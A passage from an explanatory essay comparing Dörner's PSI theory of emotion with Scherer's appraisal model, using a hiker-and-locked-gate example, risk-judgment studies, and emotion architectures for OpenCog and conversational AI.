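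The mouse simulation shows that aggression can arise from needs unrelated to aggression. This is a useful result about the theory, because it is hard to work out by hand what many interacting agents will do. It is much weaker evidence about people, because other rules could also produce more fighting when food is short. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) continues this work with agents that have five basic needs. It keeps Dörner's picture of needs as leaking tanks and lets the size of the leak vary between tanks and between agents.

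Bach's MicroPsi made the theory more explicit as a software design. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, Cai Zhenhua investigated an implementation in OpenCog, a software framework for building general artificial intelligence, using simple virtual agents that explored a three-dimensional world. This version became known as OpenPsi, and Cai and colleagues later used it in video games.

These programs show that the modulators can be defined precisely enough for a computer to run, and that they work in settings other than Dörner's island. The programs could succeed even if people worked differently. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a description of the framework's successor, calls the approach "in some ways crude and oversimplified" but says it adequately explains how emotions connect with the rest of a cognitive system. It also describes the approach as a useful way to give artificial systems rough counterparts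 of human emotions, where their builders want them.

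## How the account differs from appraisal theories

Psi's fear comes from low certainty and low competence, whatever has lowered them. Appraisal theories start from how a person evaluates a particular event. On these theories, a hiker fears a bear because they judge it dangerous and doubt they can deal with it.

*A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion* (Sander, Grandjean and Scherer, 2005) credits the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus with introducing the term "appraisal" in the 1960s. In Lazarus's view, as *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025) describes it, an emotion is a process in which an appraisal causes everything else: an inclination to act, bodily changes and a subjective feeling. If the hiker notices that the bear is a wooden sculpture, the appraisal changes and the fear should go, though the hiker's heart may take a minute to slow down.

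### Scherer's checks

Klaus Scherer's component process model is a more detailed appraisal theory. It divides the evaluation into 13 checks, which serve to answer four broad questions:

- Relevance: Is the event sudden, unfamiliar or unpredictable? Is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself? Does it matter to my needs and goals?
- Implications: Who or what caused it, and was it on purpose? What will probably follow? Does it differ from what I expected? Does it help or obstruct my goals? How urgent is it?
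- Coping potential: Can anyone influence it? Do I have the power to do so? If not, can I live with it?
- Fit with norms: Does it meet my own standards? Does it meet those of my group?

Sander and colleagues illustrate the checks with a flowerpot that hits someone on the head. People can do little about a hurricane that launches the pot, but someone with enough strength, money or charm may be able to stop an angry partner from throwing it. Anyone else can adapt by wearing a helmet or getting used to being hit occasionally.

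The checks need not involve deliberate thought. Sander and colleagues distinguish between innate reactions (such as those to sudden loud noises), mostly automatic learned associations, and conscious reasoning. So a person's coping potential can be anything from available energy to problem-solving skill.

### One blocked path in both theories

Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, recommend breaking emotion theories into their separate assumptions and restating these in common terms. A simple event is enough to do this for PSI theory and appraisal theories. Suppose a thirsty hiker on the way to a spring finds a locked gate across a path that was open last week.

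| What happens | Scherer's model | PSI theory |
|---|---|---|
| The gate comes into view | The hiker registers something new that differs from what they expected | An uncertainty signal lowers certainty, and arousal rises |
| The gate blocks the way to water | It obstructs an important goal, and the matter is urgent if the hiker is very thirsty | The unmet need for water keeps draining competence |
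| The hiker fails to open it | The hiker judges whether anyone can influence the gate and whether they have the power to | The failure lowers competence further, and arousal rises again |
| The hiker considers who put it there | Blame depends on who did it, why, and whether it was fair | There is no corresponding step |
| The hiker reacts | Probably anger if the hiker feels powerful enough, and fear or resignation if not | Attack with medium competence, flight or hesitation with low competence |

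The two theories overlap considerably. Dörner's uncertainty signals closely resemble Scherer's checks for unpredictability and departures from expectation. Both theories also distinguish whether an event was expected from whether it was welcome. Scherer's urgency check increases readiness to act and activates the sympathetic nervous system, much as arousal does in Dörner's account.

Competence resembles the hiker's judged power over the gate, but it is a broader concept that makes fewer distinctions. Scherer separates whether anyone could influence an event from whether this person could, a distinction that competence doesn't capture. A drought that nobody could end would lower Psi's competence as much as a thirst that a cleverer robot could have avoided.

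The clearest difference is that the agent in PSI theory keeps running totals across all events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate lowers competence by 0.15 and that a hiker attacks it if competence stays above 0.4. One hiker arrives with a competence of 0.7, drops to 0.55 and rattles the gate. Another burned breakfast and lost a map that morning, so they arrive with 0.5, drop to 0.35 and turn back. In Scherer's model, the two should react alike if they judge their power over this gate to be the same. Sander and colleagues accept that moods and passing motives can strongly influence appraisals, so a bad morning could still affect the reaction, presumably by changing how the hiker judges the gate.

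Suppose a storm has blown a tree across the path, and the tree is as unexpected and as hard to move as the gate. Nothing in the 2001 version of PSI theory would make the hiker react differently to the tree than to the gate. Scherer's model predicts less anger at the tree, because nobody is to blame and nobody has broken a norm.

An experiment could vary both factors. Participants would first succeed or fail at an unrelated task, then face an obstacle caused by either a person or an accident. PSI theory predicts that the earlier failure affects emotion even among people who feel equally able to deal with the obstacle. Scherer's model predicts that the cause of the obstacle affects emotion even when the two obstacles are equally surprising and difficult. Both effects may well be real, in which case each theory leaves out a relevant variable.

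### How much of the contrast is emphasis

Scherer's model includes more than evaluation. Sander and colleagues define an emotion as an episode in which most of five systems change together in response to an event that matters to the person. These systems evaluate events, regulate the body, prepare action, express the emotion and produce the feeling by monitoring the person's state. In *Emotion and emotional competence*, Scherer likewise holds that an emotion helps a person adapt only if it rests on an appraisal suited to that person's motives and activates tendencies to act.

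PSI theory in turn contains something like appraisal. The hiker's certainty can fall only if the hiker has compared the gate with an expectation. Sander and colleagues treat automatic matching against stored schemas as one form of the novelty check, and Psi matches everything it sees in this way. So part of the dispute is about how much evaluation a process must involve to count as appraisal.

The theories still differ on what an emotion is. Dörner identifies it with a mode of processing, however that mode came about. Psi's boredom, for example, comes from a slow drift in competence that no event sets off. Scherer's definition requires a coordinated reaction to an event, so this boredom would hardly count as an emotion under it.

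In *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators*, Bach (2012) argues that appraisal models have described the behavior of emotional agents well but explain little about how emotion works inside an agent's thinking. His MicroPsi instead specifies the conditions from which emotions are supposed to emerge.

This is a fair criticism of many models. Sander and colleagues themselves complain that most rule-based appraisal models are very abstract and rarely include the underlying neural architecture. But they propose to fix this with neural networks that carry out the checks, so the gap doesn't count against appraisal theory itself. Emergence also has limits, because a researcher still decides which patterns of behaviour to call anger, even if needs and modulators produce those patterns without further instructions. For Psi's simulated face, Dörner and colleagues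 chose which muscle movements went with which internal states.

### What anger is about

Emotions are normally reactions to something a person perceives, imagines or thinks of, and the feeling seems directed at that thing. One is happy about a friend's arrival, for example. Reisenzein and colleagues count this among the few widely accepted facts about emotions. A low competence level isn't about anything in this way, since it sums up many successes and failures. The resolution level and the selection threshold affect whatever Psi happens to be doing.

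William James's theory that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes faces the same difficulty. Tappolet points out that when someone fears a bear, the fear is about the bear, not the person's bodily changes. Explaining fear by a high arousal level instead of a racing heart doesn't solve this problem.

The objection is stronger for guilt and shame. In a common distinction between them, a guilty person judges that they did something wrong, while an ashamed person judges that something is wrong with them. Both people could have the same arousal, low competence and need for approval. Scherer's check against one's own standards can account for the difference because it covers both a moral code for conduct and an ideal of the person one wants to be.

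A defender of PSI theory can reply that the settings always occur alongside a current aim, which Dörner and colleagues describe as a constantly changing bundle of information. The bundle includes the motive, its goals, the available actions, any plans and the attempts that have already failed. At the gate, the hiker's bundle would contain thirst, the spring and several failed attempts to get through. High arousal together with this content looks a lot like anger about the gate. Similarly, Psi's fear can be about a place it has learned to avoid.

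The reply works for simple cases, but the goal is not quite the object of the emotion. The hiker wants to reach the spring but is angry at the gate. The object is not always what the person attacks, either. In Dörner's example, someone throws a teacup at the wall for the sake of the crash. That person may be furious with an employer rather than the cup.

Blame requires still more, including a judgment about whether the harm was deliberate. Psi keeps a running record of what it perceives and does, most of which soon fades. When a need arises or subsides, Psi strengthens the entries from just before, and so learns which places and actions lead to damage or relief. Because it learns this from timing, if another robot rammed Psi while it was hammering on a stone, Psi might come to avoid the robot, the stone or the hammering, but it could not represent the collision as deliberate. Dörner's simulated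 mice do remember their enemies, which gives hostility a target, but they can do this without judging whether an attack was an accident.

PSI theory also has a gap in its account of emotions about the past. Tappolet raises regret and relief as problems for theories that identify emotions with inclinations to act, since nobody can change the past. They are also problems for the reply that goals supply the objects of emotions, because a person who regrets not visiting a dying friend no longer has a goal that could do so. The self-observation that Dörner and colleagues want to add for grief would help, but would have to include judgments about who did what and whether it was right. PSI theory would then include much of what is in Scherer's checks.

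PSI theory also has to explain emotions that rest on a mistake. Someone who fears a harmless spider is mistaken about the spider, and the fear should fade once they know better. A competence level can't capture this mistake because it estimates the person's abilities, though it can be a poor estimate of those. To explain the mistake, PSI theory has to rely on Psi's specific expectations about things and places, which it distinguishes from the running levels.

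### Why angry people expect things to go well

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and made riskier choices. This was true of both existing emotions and those the experimenters induced. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, so the results do not fit the idea that unpleasant emotions make the future look worse.

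Lerner and Keltner explain this with the "appraisal-tendency framework", according to which people carry the appraisals typical of an emotion into later judgments. Anger goes with a sense of certainty and control, and fear with a lack of both. In their analysis, people's judgments of control helped explain how the emotions affected their estimates.

Arousal alone would lead PSI theory to the wrong prediction. It is high in both emotions and makes comparison coarse, so frightened people should be overoptimistic too. Competence offers a way out, because a Psi with little of it doesn't trust its own abilities. One could combine the two effects like this:

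judged chance of success = actual chance + error from coarse comparison − discount for low competence

Suppose the actual chance is 0.5 and coarse comparison adds 0.15 to the estimate in both anger and fear. If the discount is 0.05 in anger and 0.30 in fear, the angry person estimates 0.60 and the frightened person 0.35. A calm, happy person with neither the error nor the discount would estimate 0.50. This is closer to the angry person's estimate than to the frightened person's, the same pattern Lerner and Keltner found.

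So PSI theory can reproduce the pattern, but only with suitable numbers. With a discount of 0.10 for fear, the frightened person would also be overoptimistic, at 0.55. They could even be more optimistic than the angry person, because they should be more aroused, and arousal would raise their optimism about their plans. The discount has to outweigh this effect, but the theory doesn't specify any weights. The theory also suggests a new test. If angry people's optimism comes from coarse comparison, it should shrink when they have to go through their options detail by detail, while happy people's optimism should not.

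Certainty is harder to reconcile. In the obstacle example, anger begins with a surprise that lowers certainty, whereas the appraisal-tendency framework associates anger with high certainty. But Dörner's certainty level measures how predictable the hiker's day has been, while certainty in the framework means how sure the hiker is about the event. The hiker may be quite sure who locked the gate even after a thoroughly unpredictable day. Competence concerns a person's own abilities, so it should affect estimates of how well their plans will go more than estimates of dangers nobody can influence.

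The framework now has weaker support. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), a replication of the 2001 work, added hope, a pleasant emotion that the framework treats as low in certainty and control. Hopeful people should therefore judge risks somewhat like fearful people, but the results for hope did not support the framework's assumptions. Chambers (2024) recommended the report in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. If hopeful people have low competence, the result for hope would also count against the competence explanation, because PSI theory would then predict pessimism too.

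### Designs that use both

Some later programs combine the two approaches. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, its developers have connected the Psi model with Scherer's to guide the design of emotions for humanoid robots and avatars. The combination suits a robot with a face because Scherer's model covers which events call for a reaction and how the reaction shows, while PSI theory covers how the robot's planning should change meanwhile.

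Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose a more explicit division of labour for programs that talk with people. It builds on OpenPsi, but its needs are suited to conversation, such as competence, reducing uncertainty and caring for the user. The needs determine what the program pursues. Six modulators determine how it does so:

- valence, the pleasant or unpleasant tone of its processing
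- arousal
- dominance, the tendency to approach or avoid
- resolution level
- focus, which includes the selection threshold
- exteroception, the balance between attention to the user and attention to itself

The program sets these modulators from its needs before it appraises the situation. It then interprets the user's message under those settings, so it can interpret the same message differently when it is in a different state. The appraisal identifies the kind of situation, the needs at stake and whether the program, the user or something else caused it. An appraisal can change the modulators only later, after the program's action has changed its needs.

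Mikeda and Goertzel call the state before an action a "feeling" and reserve "emotion" for the evaluation afterwards. This evaluation compares the actual change in needs with the expected change. In their example, a student arrives in distress. The program's needs to care for the student and be competent rise sharply, and its feeling is concern. It responds with empathy and then guides the student's breathing. If this helps, the emotion is something like relief, which makes the program more likely to respond the same way in similar situations.

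Some appraisal still happens before the modulators change. The student's distress can raise the need to give care only if the program has already recognised it as distress, which in Scherer's terms is part of the relevance check.

The example also departs from Dörner's rules by combining high arousal with a raised resolution level. Mikeda and Goertzel allow this by making the resolution level depend on the difference between the strength of the needs and their urgency, so an agent thinks more carefully when its needs are strong but can wait. A worried agent could then think in detail, which is difficult under Dörner's rules because he links arousal to coarse comparison.

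Mikeda and Goertzel present a design rather than a complete working system, so their work provides no evidence about human emotions. Their design gives a PSI-based agent the attribution that PSI lacks. The agent could develop something like anger when it blames the user for a failure, and something like guilt when it blames itself. A single label for "self" cannot separate guilt from shame, because the agent would also have to distinguish a bad action from a fault in itself.
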